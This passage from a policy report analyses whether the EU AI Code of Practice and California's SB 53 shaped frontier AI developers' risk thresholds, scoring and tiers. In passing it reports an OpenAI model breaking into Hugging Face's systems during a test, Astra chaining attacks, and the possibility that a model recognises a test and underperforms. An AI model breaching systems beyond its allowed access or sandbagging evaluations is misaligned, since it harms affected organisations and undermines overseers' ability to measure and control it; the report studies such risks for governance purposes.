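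Competition is a harder case. Anthropic's voluntary policy allows it to proceed even if it decides that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry. It can justify this partly by arguing that its own models add little to the danger, but its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve. Google can also consider that another company's model has the same dangerous ability and weaker safeguards. The Code doesn't define "acceptable" risk, so a signatory could try to include competitors' behaviour in its criteria for accepting risk. The AI Office could object that another company's carelessness doesn't make the signatory's model safer.

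The use of separate documents also weakens the usual argument for a Brussels effect, which assumes that a company has one framework for all its markets. OpenAI and Anthropic now each have a voluntary policy and a compliance document. The compliance documents are also meant to comply with California's law, not just the EU's, but each company can change either of its documents without changing the other. Their contents already differ. Anthropic's cyber thresholds now appear only in its compliance document, and OpenAI's promise to halt development appears only in its voluntary policy.

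### Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' policies, including those of Amazon and Microsoft but not Mistral. It uses the pre-Code versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies. Anterola and colleagues report METR's finding that nine of the twelve had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development.

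Amazon and Microsoft therefore already had policies to adapt for the Code. Mistral had no published policy, so it may have had to write its tiers from scratch. If so, the Code could have affected Mistral, the only European company among the seven main signatories, more than it affected the American companies, even if little of the result is public.

### Did a risk tier delay or restrict a model in the EU?

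The best-documented delay concerns OpenAI's Astra model. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical cyber threshold. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements.

Another OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. After that incident and the early evidence about Astra, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which trains models using rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also reports that the company put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August.

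*Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 1 September, concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so. In one test, Astra built a chain of attacks that took control of a computer when its browser opened a web page. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. In a test of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI planned to release Astra soon but to limit its advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first.

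These decisions set OpenAI back, and it linked many of them to a capability threshold. But OpenAI wrote that threshold in April 2025, before the Code was final, and none of its three posts about Astra mentions the EU or the Code. The delay also affected the model's development as a whole, and OpenAI didn't describe any separate restriction for European users. Astra is therefore good evidence that a threshold can slow a developer down, but it isn't good evidence that the EU changed where OpenAI set the threshold.

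The Code could still affect future frameworks. Because OpenAI copied its Critical threshold into Tier 3, Astra also reaches the highest cyber tier in the company's public summary for the Code. A signatory must always have at least one tier that its model hasn't reached, so OpenAI should need a fourth tier. It may have wanted one even without the Code. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework to better reflect the capabilities of future models.

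OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, discusses the company's work under the Code and describes its frameworks, outside testing and work on labelling AI-generated content. It doesn't name any model that OpenAI delayed, restricted or changed for the EU. It does report that OpenAI gave European cyber agencies and operators of critical infrastructure access to its most advanced cyber models to help them improve their defences. Neither OpenAI's public summary nor version 3.1 of Google's framework contains a capability threshold or release restriction that applies only in the EU.

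### The changes by type

| Type of change | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| New category | Loss of control, with mostly exploratory tiers; harmful manipulation, without a published tier | Harmful manipulation, with an exploratory threshold | Cyber offence, in the compliance framework only |
| Lower trigger | None clear | New level for weapons that could cause "significant but not severe" harm | None clear |
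| Higher or missing trigger | Possibly a later trigger for expert-level AI in the compliance document | None listed in its record of changes | Entry-level AI research threshold removed; undecided cyber category dropped from the voluntary policy |
| Stronger safeguard | More protection for Astra, under a threshold that predates the Code | Security Level 2+; risk assessments for misalignment | None clear |
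| Weaker safeguard | Promise to halt development is missing from the public summary but remains in the older framework | None listed in its record of changes | Pledge to keep risks below acceptable levels no longer applies regardless of competitors |
| New wording | High and Critical become Tiers 2 and 3; lower figures for severe harm | Fuller account of how it manages risk; glossary | Revised threshold for novel weapons, direction unclear |

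## Are the resulting thresholds strict, measurable and comparable?

If the Code is shaping developers' thresholds, those thresholds should be getting easier to measure and more alike, because signatories have to write measurable tiers and justify them to the same office. Several groups have compared companies' frameworks closely enough to test this, though they mostly used documents from 2025.

### What SaferAI's scores reward

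SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, made the most detailed comparison. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%.

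The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and governs its decisions. Thresholds belong mainly to the analysis group, which covers whether the company says how much risk it will accept, defines the capabilities that trigger safeguards, sets standards for those safeguards, and promises to stop if it can't meet them. Firm commitments score higher than phrases like "we may consider". The criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have managed serious risks for decades, so low scores partly reflect how new the field is.

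| Developer | Overall score | Risk analysis, including thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |

Anthropic leads overall largely because of its governance, which includes a way for staff to report breaches anonymously. On risk analysis, it scores no higher than Google DeepMind or xAI. Meta, which refused to sign the Code, comes second. Small gaps between companies mean little, because the scoring involves judgement. AI Lab Watch, another rating project, used a wider range of evidence and gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%.

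Nearly all the companies share the same weaknesses. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and none stated this as a probability of a given amount of harm. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for numerical capability thresholds, and all twelve did for numerical standards for safeguards against misuse, such as a limit on how often attackers get past the filters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise found that frameworks typically lack explicit numerical risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power.

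These scores don't measure how strict a threshold is. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a commitment was present, so a company could score well for a clear threshold that it had set too high to catch a dangerous model.

Like the Future of Life Institute's tables, SaferAI's scores are mostly a baseline for judging the Code. They cover the same Anthropic and OpenAI frameworks, and SaferAI finished scoring before the Commission could fine anyone. But Google DeepMind and xAI both revised their frameworks during the study, after signing, and both frameworks became less specific in places. Google had two cyber thresholds with numerical benchmarks in version 2.0 and one without numbers in version 3.0. For AI research, it replaced its example of twice the 2020–2024 rate of progress with "substantially accelerating from historical rates". In August 2025, a month after releasing Grok 4, xAI removed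 specific capability thresholds that had appeared in its February draft. Grok 4 had exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds.

The METR counts mentioned earlier changed little between the March and December 2025 editions, which cover the same twelve companies. The same nine companies had capability thresholds in both editions, while Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had none. The number with conditions for halting deployment rose from eight to nine with the addition of xAI, and the number with conditions for halting development rose from seven to eight with the addition of NVIDIA.

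However, a condition for halting can be weak. xAI's framework says the company "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if it finds the risks "material and unjustifiable". METR counts this as a condition for halting deployment, but Stelling and colleagues call it heavily hedged.

### Similar words, different measurements

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use similar language for their lower biological thresholds. Each describes a model that gives people with limited expertise or resources substantial help towards a weapon.

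The companies use different baselines to measure how much a model helps an attacker. METR's excerpts show that OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. Meta's highest threshold requires a model to "uniquely enable" an attack. If a new model were far more useful than a 2021 search engine but no better than a model anyone can already download, it could reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Meta's.

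*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that comparing each model with earlier AI can normalise intolerable risks, because each increase in risk looks small. It also finds that companies often don't specify whether a threshold assumes a novice or an expert attacker. An expert may get much more out of the same model, so a company that tests only with novices could underestimate the danger.

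Even a company's own testers can struggle to apply the wording of its thresholds. In its April 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.7, quoted by Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic wrote of the lower biological threshold that "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes". Anthropic thought that "many models already" gave significant help on a literal reading of the upper threshold, which concerns novel weapons. It considered that reading a poor guide to the risk it had in mind, said it would probably revise the wording, and did so the following month. The change probably brought the text closer to how Anthropic already judged its models, which would make the written threshold harder to reach.

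The companies' cyberattack thresholds also use different criteria. OpenAI's lower threshold is based on what a model can do, such as automating attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". Google's depends on whether the model's help would cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". A model could therefore reach OpenAI's threshold but not Google's, for instance if Google judged that few attackers would use it successfully.

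Two models launched in April 2026 show how developers' policies can treat similar capabilities differently. According to the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as having reached its High threshold, added safeguards and set up a programme for trusted users. Mythos Preview triggered no cyber safeguards under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which, unlike the company's compliance framework, has no cyber threshold. Anthropic could still add protections voluntarily, but outsiders couldn't have predicted them from that policy.

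### Converting thresholds into expected harm

Anterola and colleagues propose translating thresholds like these into a common unit, the extra harm that a model would be expected to cause in a year. For each type of attack:

extra harm = (attempts × chance of success × harm per success, with AI) − (the same product without AI)

Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year at one kind of fraud, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $100,000. That is 200 successes and $20 million in harm. With a new model's help, they make 12,000 attempts and 3% succeed, which is 360 successes and $36 million. The model adds $16 million in harm a year.

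The extra harm also depends on how the company releases the model. If the acceptable limit were $4 million, the company would have to cut criminals' effective use of the model to a quarter of what it would be with open public access. It could try checking identities, monitoring use or allowing fewer users, and an auditor could test whether these measures achieved the reduction.

For a model as capable as Mythos Preview, the paper estimates that public access would cause $67.9 billion in extra harm a year. To reduce this to $1 billion, a figure borrowed from California's law, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level. The paper presents these numbers as illustrations. Its starting estimate for global cybercrime, $500 billion a year, could be from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and most of the other inputs are the paper's own assumptions. California's $1 billion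 also refers to a single incident rather than a year's total.

The estimate counts only the harm from additional attacks. It leaves out AI's help to defenders, which would lower the harm, and any increase in existing attackers' success, which would raise it. In the fraud example, leaving out existing attackers' increased success would reduce the estimated extra harm from $16 million to $6 million.

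A bigger problem is that a $1 billion limit wouldn't separate dangerous models from ordinary ones. About 73% of the $67.9 billion comes from common crimes such as phishing and email fraud. By the paper's calculation, a model that never completed the simulated network attack would still add $49.9 billion, about fifty times the limit.

The paper therefore proposes a trigger other than the dollar figure. A company would strengthen its safeguards once its model can complete the whole simulated attack with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. The budget has to be fixed because models do better with more tokens, and their performance hadn't levelled off at the largest budget tested. Under this rule, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would both have needed stronger safeguards.

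The proposal also requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky attempt. But with the proposal's statistical method, a single success always meets this condition, so it adds nothing. One success in ten attempts, for example, gives a lower bound of about 0.25%. The number of attempts matters more, since a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten.

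This common minimum might have come too late for the leading models. The paper appeared in July 2026, and by September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the company's much higher Critical threshold. Anterola and colleagues think a common threshold at that level is unachievable for now, because they found no equivalent at Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

### Why there is no common biological threshold yet

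Anterola and colleagues also tried the method on biological weapons, counting casualties instead of dollars, but couldn't derive a threshold. Cyberattacks happen constantly, so researchers can check their estimates against incident records. Experts can also estimate the number of attempts, the success rate and the harm for sophisticated biological attacks, but these attacks are so rare that nobody has good data to check the estimates against.

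The available tests don't fill the gap. A suitable test would cover everything from planning to delivery, still be difficult for the best models, and have been validated by more than one company. Leading models have largely mastered the written questions about planning. Anthropic's trials, which measure how much a model improves people's laboratory plans, cover more of the process, but outsiders can't repeat them. In those trials, Claude Opus 4 improved plans by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below the warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The samples were small and the results came without error margins, so the rise and the fall may both be due to chance. A model might also recognise the test and underperform.

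A single figure is hard to interpret because AI helps more with some stages than others. Suppose planning succeeds half the time and the practical stages together succeed once in a thousand attempts. A model that made planning always succeed would double the overall chance, but only from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000.

The paper therefore proposes that a future threshold count only help with the practical bottlenecks, such as obtaining materials. Experts would estimate the model's effect on each stage, and a simulation would combine the estimates and their uncertainty. The threshold would apply if the 90th-percentile result passed a level set in advance, such as a doubling of the chance of success. Researchers don't yet have the estimates this requires. A consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI is working on the problem in connection with the AI Act, with SaferAI in charge of the risk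 modelling. If it succeeds, the EU could influence how companies measure biological risk before it influences where they set their thresholds.

The practical barriers may not last, because laboratory automation and specialised biological design tools are weakening them. A threshold that leaves out planning could therefore need revision soon.

### A threshold for automated AI research

Anterola and colleagues look at the pace of AI progress rather than estimating the harm it could cause, because faster progress could worsen many different risks. All three companies already mention pace. OpenAI's upper threshold is a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's includes a doubling of the expected rate of progress over a year. Google refers to substantial acceleration without giving a figure.

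OpenAI's and Anthropic's versions are closer than they look, because both amount to 12 months more progress than usual. Three months at five times the normal rate (OpenAI) produce 15 months of progress, and a year at double the rate (Anthropic) produces 24. The paper proposes a common threshold of five times a company's earlier trend for at least three months, measured with an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks.

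The threshold was tested on Mythos Preview, using Anthropic's version of the index. The model scored 161, compared with 145 for Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier. That is an increase of about 44 points a year, which is 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16 points a year but still below the threshold.

The proposal is much easier for outsiders to check than the companies' own wording, but it is also more lenient than Anthropic's. A company that progressed at four times its earlier trend for a year would gain 36 extra months of progress without crossing the proposed threshold. Anthropic's threshold could apply long before that if automation was a plausible cause. The proposal is intended as a minimum that all three companies might accept. Companies could also affect the result by delaying a release, since the calculation usually has to rely on release dates.

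### Should companies share a threshold?

The case for a common minimum is that without one, companies have a reason to copy whoever is least strict. According to Anterola and colleagues, a company with a weak or unverifiable trigger can release its model sooner while claiming much the same commitments as its competitors, which puts pressure on them to follow. A common minimum would limit this and still let any company be stricter. Google DeepMind accepts part of the argument. It writes in its framework that the framework will reduce the risk to society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

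Several companies' frameworks also include comparisons with competitors. Stelling and colleagues point out that when one company lowers its standards, the baseline for the others falls too.

The opposing view is that nobody knows enough yet to set numerical thresholds. Microsoft, quoted by METR, defends qualitative thresholds because they "offer important flexibility" while the understanding of risk is still developing. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) finds no clear methods for defining acceptable risk or linking it to capabilities. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the variety of frameworks makes standardisation harder, but think it may also reveal which approaches work best. Fixed tests also go out of date. Leading models now solve about 93% of Cybench, a well-known set of hacking challenges, so a threshold based on it would no longer distinguish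 between them.

Stelling and colleagues report a different objection from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: a fixed threshold could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if its competitors went ahead with weaker safeguards. This is a good argument against one company committing to a fixed threshold alone, but it supports a minimum that binds all developers.

The argument that the science is immature is convincing for biology, where the people who tried hardest to derive a number couldn't. It is weaker for cyberattacks, because testers have already run the same simulated attack on models from several companies.

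Trying a variety of methods will show which are better only if someone can compare the results, which is currently difficult. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a review using STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, found that no company's model report met the standard's criteria. Companies could fix much of this without agreeing on a threshold. If they all reported the same few tests, with the same budgets and numbers of attempts, outsiders could see which company's safeguards start later.

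## Did the EU cause these changes, or would they have happened anyway?

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) examined whether the AI Act, then still a proposal, would have a "Brussels effect", a term coined by the legal scholar Anu Bradford. It distinguishes a de facto effect, in which companies voluntarily apply EU rules abroad, from a de jure effect, in which other governments adopt similar rules. Anderljung later became a vice-chair of the Code's drafting, and so helped write part of the EU regime whose influence he had forecast.

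### When a company applies an EU rule everywhere

A de facto effect depends on two decisions. A company first decides whether the EU market is worth the cost of complying. If it stays, it decides whether to sell the compliant version everywhere or keep a second version for the rest of the world.

Suppose a developer makes €800 million a year in profit in the EU, and the AI Office persuades it to add a safeguard costing €30 million a year. The developer will stay in the EU, but it may not use the safeguard elsewhere. Suppose a separate EU version would cost another €50 million a year. If the safeguard would reduce the developer's annual profit outside the EU by only €20 million, it will use the safeguard everywhere. If the reduction would be €200 million, it will pay for two versions, and users outside the EU will see no change.

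Siegmann and Anderljung give five conditions that make a single worldwide version more likely:

- a large market, served by a few multinational firms;
- EU rules that are stricter than other countries' in at least some respects;
- a regulator that can write workable rules and punish breaches;
- customers who keep buying when the product changes;
- a high cost of keeping two versions.

The market condition holds, because a handful of multinational companies build the leading models and Europe is too big for any of them to give up lightly. They can still withhold individual products, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept its multimodal Llama models out of the EU. Meta blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment, though that dispute was mainly about data protection. Most of the Code's duties require staff time and testing, which is not a good reason to leave the European market.

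Customers are unlikely to leave over most safeguards either, since few people pay for a chatbot to ask about pathogens. Cyber safeguards are more likely to drive customers away, because security professionals have legitimate reasons to ask a model to find software flaws and may switch to a competitor if a filter blocks them.

The regulator's capacity is more doubtful. In the statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs of the Safety and Security chapter praised the AI Office's staff but wrote that there were too few of them. They wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. The Commission also could not fine a provider of general-purpose models before August 2026, and by then the companies had made most of the changes in their frameworks.

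Of the conditions for a Brussels effect, strictness matters most for thresholds, and the EU mostly fails to meet it. The Code lets companies set their own thresholds, so there is no European threshold for them to apply in Texas or Japan. The Code is more demanding about the list of risks, testing, security and reporting, so any Brussels effect should show up in those areas.

The cost of keeping two versions also depends on what the company would have to duplicate. A second policy document costs very little, and OpenAI and Anthropic each have one. A company can switch an output filter on or off depending on where the user is. But it can't protect only its European customers from the theft of a model's weights, because a thief gets the same model from a server in Oregon as from one in Dublin. And a company that has studied manipulation before a European launch already has the results for every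 other market.

The theory therefore predicts more influence on security, testing and the list of risks than on thresholds. Siegmann and Anderljung similarly thought that the Act's requirements for risk management, record-keeping and cybersecurity in "high-risk" systems were particularly likely to spread. They were less sure about general-purpose models, but thought an effect was possible if complying required fundamental changes to the model. The companies' actions fit the theory fairly well. Three of them added harmful manipulation to their lists of risks, Google raised its recommended security, and OpenAI kept its weapons and cyber thresholds almost word for word. But the same pattern could have arisen without the EU if the companies had their own reasons for each change.

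### What companies had already promised in Seoul

Most developers had agreed to set thresholds before the Code had a first draft. In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to define its own thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below the thresholds.

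All seven of the Code's main signatories signed the Seoul commitments, and so did Meta. The Paris deadline is the most likely reason that Google's version 2.0 and xAI's first draft both date from February 2025. The EU didn't originate these thresholds, or the basic idea that a company should stop if its safeguards aren't good enough.

But the Seoul promises were voluntary, and not every company kept them. Mistral signed and then published no framework, so if it has since written risk tiers, the Code is probably the reason.

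The Code's drafters borrowed from these commitments. The first draft, in November 2024, required a tier at which the risk would be "intolerable absent appropriate safeguards", close to the Seoul wording. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues), published that December, cites the Seoul commitments in its measure on whether governments and other outsiders influence release decisions. It also describes "if-then" requirements, under which a company that finds capability X in a model must put safeguard Y in place. Anthropic's policy had worked this way since 2023.

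In the same draft, the chairs wanted signatories to learn from one another by taking account of other companies' published frameworks when keeping their own up to date. One suggested indicator of success was that a framework matched those of similar providers in "rigor, breadth, and depth". The chairs added that a framework didn't have to be the most conservative to count as state of the art.

Companies could also have responded to drafts of the Code before it was final. METR based an earlier version of its sample framework on the third draft, and a company could have started adapting in spring 2025 too. The EU may therefore have influenced changes made shortly before July 2025.

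Because the Code's drafters borrowed so much from companies' existing policies, a framework that resembles the Code may only reflect those policies. Better evidence comes from where the Code departed from what companies were doing, most clearly on harmful manipulation. OpenAI, on its own judgement, stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, five months after the drafters had put persuasion and manipulation on their list. It brought manipulation back only after signing the Code.

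The opposite case is AI that automates AI research. The Code's first draft listed it as a separate systemic risk, but it isn't one of the four specified risks in the final version. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have thresholds for it anyway, so companies evidently don't need an EU requirement to track a danger they take seriously.

### How the Code lost its common scale

The EU might have had more influence on thresholds if the drafters had kept a clause from December 2024.

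Under the November draft, companies would have to sort dangerous capabilities, tendencies and other sources of risk into "tiers of severity". The chairs hadn't decided what those tiers would be, and asked respondents whether a standard or consensus was already forming.

The December draft went much further. Under Measure 4.2, companies had to set at least one tier for each identified risk at which the risk was unacceptable, possibly in the absence of safeguards, and justify their choice. Where possible, they would define their tiers "on a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". They would also follow any guidance from the AI Office, including on which level of risk was unacceptable.

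That clause gave the AI Office a way to set a threshold, which it can't easily do now. The office could, for example, have published guidance under which a model becomes unacceptable without strong safeguards once it doubles a novice's chance of making a known pathogen. A signatory whose tier began at a fivefold increase would then have been out of line with guidance it had agreed to follow. Tiers from OpenAI and Google would also have been easier to compare. However, the clause applied only "where possible" and where guidance was available, and no such guidance existed.

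The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, March 2025) removed all the numerical performance indicators, such as the target that 100% of identified risks should have an unacceptable tier. The chairs told readers not to expect any in the final text. According to a summary by the legal publisher Lexis+, under the revised approach each provider would divide risks into acceptable and unacceptable tiers and define the criteria for deciding when its safeguards had made a risk acceptable.

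The final Code, published in July, has neither the common scale nor the clause on guidance about the unacceptable level of risk. Companies must still read the chapter in line with the AI Office's general guidance, but this gives the Office a much weaker basis for influencing where they set that level.

The final text is stricter than the December draft in one respect. The draft let a company define its tiers by expected harm or by a harmful scenario, without mentioning what the model could do. The final text requires measurable tiers based on capabilities. A company therefore has to be clearer about what it is measuring, but has more freedom to decide what level counts as dangerous.

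### Who asked for changes

The chairs received 427 submissions to the first consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second, and held separate workshops for the companies the Code would bind.

Microsoft's position is unusually easy to follow because its German subsidiary had to disclose its lobbying papers. According to Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2024), an entry in the German parliament's public register, the subsidiary sent papers on the Code to Germany's economics ministry in February and April 2025. Microsoft had reason to lobby a national government because member states sit on the board that assesses the Code.

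In the first of these, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, Microsoft called much of the systemic-risk section overly prescriptive. It objected to a requirement to commit a set percentage of engineering hours, to detailed security rules, to "non-restrictive" access for outside evaluators and to reviews of the framework every six months. It didn't mention risk tiers or the common scale.

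The final Code includes some of the changes Microsoft wanted. It requires a framework review every 12 months instead of every six, and lets companies replace listed security measures with others that achieve the same objectives. But evaluators can still get access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. In its April paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft welcomed several improvements but still found parts of the draft inflexible and beyond the Act's requirements. The overlap between Microsoft's requests and the final Code doesn't prove that Microsoft caused the changes, because other companies had similar complaints.

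The chairs documented one concession. The first draft would have required a Model Report to match what the company used internally to decide on a release. Respondents warned that legal departments might then demand approval before staff could research a risk, and the chairs removed the requirement in December. The worry was reasonable, but the change also made it easier for a company to give the regulator a tidier account than its executives saw.

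Trade associations mostly wanted a lighter text. *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the technology sector was still unhappy with the third draft. Twelve European digital associations called it "encouraging - but still insufficient" in an open letter and complained about reporting duties, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. By July the Business Software Alliance, which represents companies such as Microsoft and Adobe, was more positive about the final text, particularly its protection of trade secrets (coverage reproduced in BSA, 2025).

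The US government also intervened in April 2025, when its mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to argue against adopting the Code in its form at the time.

Civil society groups pushed the other way, mainly over which risks developers had to assess. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objected that the main list of risks left out discrimination and harm to privacy, although the Act's definition of systemic risk covers fundamental rights. Several members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act made a similar protest the same month. But not everyone outside the big developers wanted a longer list. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) criticised the third draft for keeping two of the "most problematic categories of systemic risk" while weakening transparency.

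Supporters of a longer list of risks partly succeeded. The December draft only encouraged companies to consider risks beyond the main list. The final Code requires them to consider a wider set, including risks to fundamental rights, but doesn't require them to treat those risks as systemic.

Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, blamed technology companies for weakening the Code. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* quotes their finding that "Big Tech enjoyed structural advantages from early on in the process". The workshops for providers lend this some support, though a regulator writing detailed technical rules has good reason to consult those who must carry them out.

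None of these documents shows who, if anyone, asked the chairs to remove the common scale. General pressure for flexibility is a plausible cause. The chairs also referred to difficult trade-offs and legal constraints, and Article 55 doesn't specify a level of acceptable risk on which to base a common scale. Science was also an obstacle, since more than a year later Anterola and colleagues still couldn't derive a common biological threshold. The chairs may therefore have dropped the promise of a common scale because nobody could have kept it.

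When a company helps shape a rule during drafting and then complies with it easily, its compliance is poor evidence that the rule changed anything. This applies particularly to OpenAI's weapons and cyber tiers, because the final Code allowed OpenAI to take them from its existing framework.

### California as the rival explanation

A California law also gave these companies a reason to rewrite these documents at about the same time. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, including the thresholds they use. Like the Code, it lets each company choose its own thresholds.

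OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* combines California's harm figures with the Code's four risk categories. Its definition of loss of control also draws on both. It starts with the inability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", as the Code does, then adds, from California's law, conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

OpenAI also credits industry practice, international standards and "Responsible Scaling Policies", an idea it says METR first proposed. The document therefore draws on voluntary policy, even though OpenAI wrote it for regulators and describes its purpose as meeting the "baseline legal requirements" of several laws.

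Anthropic gave a California law, SB 53, as its main reason. When it announced its compliance framework, it discussed SB 53 at length and called for a similar federal law, but named no European rule. It described much of the content as "an evolution of practices we've followed for years". It said the law was valuable because companies could no longer quietly abandon those practices as competition intensified.

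Anthropic has an interest in describing its policy as the model that legislators followed, but its account fits the dates. Its first policy came out more than two years before SB 53 took effect.

California's influence is also easier to see, because SB 53 requires publication while the Code relies mostly on confidential reports to the AI Office. Outsiders who compare public documents are therefore looking mainly at the kind of text that California requires.

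#### What California can't explain

California's definition of catastrophic risk covers weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes committed by a model without human oversight, and models that escape their developers' control. It doesn't cover harmful manipulation. That makes manipulation a useful test of the EU's influence, because a company following only California's definition would have had no reason to add it.

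xAI comes closest to a controlled comparison. The framework it wrote for California had no manipulation category, and the one it based on the Code six months later had one. xAI's models had improved in between, but that doesn't explain why it organised the new version around the Code's terms.

The other companies fit the same pattern. Anthropic announced its compliance framework with California in mind and didn't list manipulation, while OpenAI wrote for both California and the EU and did list it. Google also added manipulation in September 2025, a week before Newsom signed SB 53, so California is an unlikely cause there too. But Google is the weakest of the three cases for the EU's influence, because it had been researching manipulation and might have added the category anyway.

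The timing of the later changes also suggests that the EU influenced them. OpenAI published its framework on 28 May 2026, nine weeks before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, and xAI's new version took effect on 30 June, less than five weeks before it did. California's SB 53 had already been in effect for nearly five months when OpenAI published, so that law alone gave neither company an obvious reason to choose those months.

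What the EU gained at OpenAI and xAI was a category, however, and not a published threshold.

#### New York

New York's RAISE Act adds little to the explanation. The state legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law. Under the version she signed, its duties were due to start in January 2027, after all the changes considered here. A company may have prepared for it early, but much the same preparation would have served for California's law.

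### Did the EU influence the state laws?

If California had copied the EU's rules, the EU would be partly responsible even for changes that developers made to comply with California law. Siegmann and Anderljung thought it plausible that California would copy the EU, since it had already adopted similar data protection laws. They suggested that state laws might later lead companies to lobby for a federal law, but thought the US government was much less likely to copy the EU directly.

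The second half of that forecast has partly come true, since Anthropic used SB 53 to argue for a federal standard. The first half is harder to support. In August 2024, California's legislature passed an earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers of very large models to write safety protocols. Newsom vetoed it that September, two months before the first draft of the Code. Requiring frontier developers to write such documents was therefore already a well-established idea among California's lawmakers.

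Some people worked on both the EU's Code and California's AI policy. Rishi Bommasani, for example, was a vice-chair of the Code's group on transparency and copyright and a lead writer of the expert report on frontier AI that Newsom commissioned after the veto. This overlap makes some influence likely, in one direction or the other, but it doesn't show that any clause in SB 53 came from the EU.

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to Newsom proposing that California treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if the developer had signed the Code or had a safety agreement with a US federal agency. This resembles a mechanism Siegmann and Anderljung describe, in which a company that already has to follow EU rules lobbies other governments for equivalent ones. OpenAI probably wanted to reduce duplication. If California had agreed, signing the Code would have become one way to comply with the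 requirements of the state where most of the leading developers are based.

California didn't adopt the proposal. The law that Newsom signed the following month requires companies to publish a framework, even if they have signed the Code, and to describe how they incorporate international standards into it.

Common sources explain the similarity between the EU and California laws better than copying does. Anthropic's 2023 policy, METR's proposals and the Seoul commitments came first, and legislators in both places could read them. If this explanation is right, the EU and California both turned an existing industry practice into a duty, and neither was needed for the practice to begin.

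### The decisions of 30 November 2026

Two recent announcements offer a further check, because they concern how fast companies develop AI and not just what they write about it.

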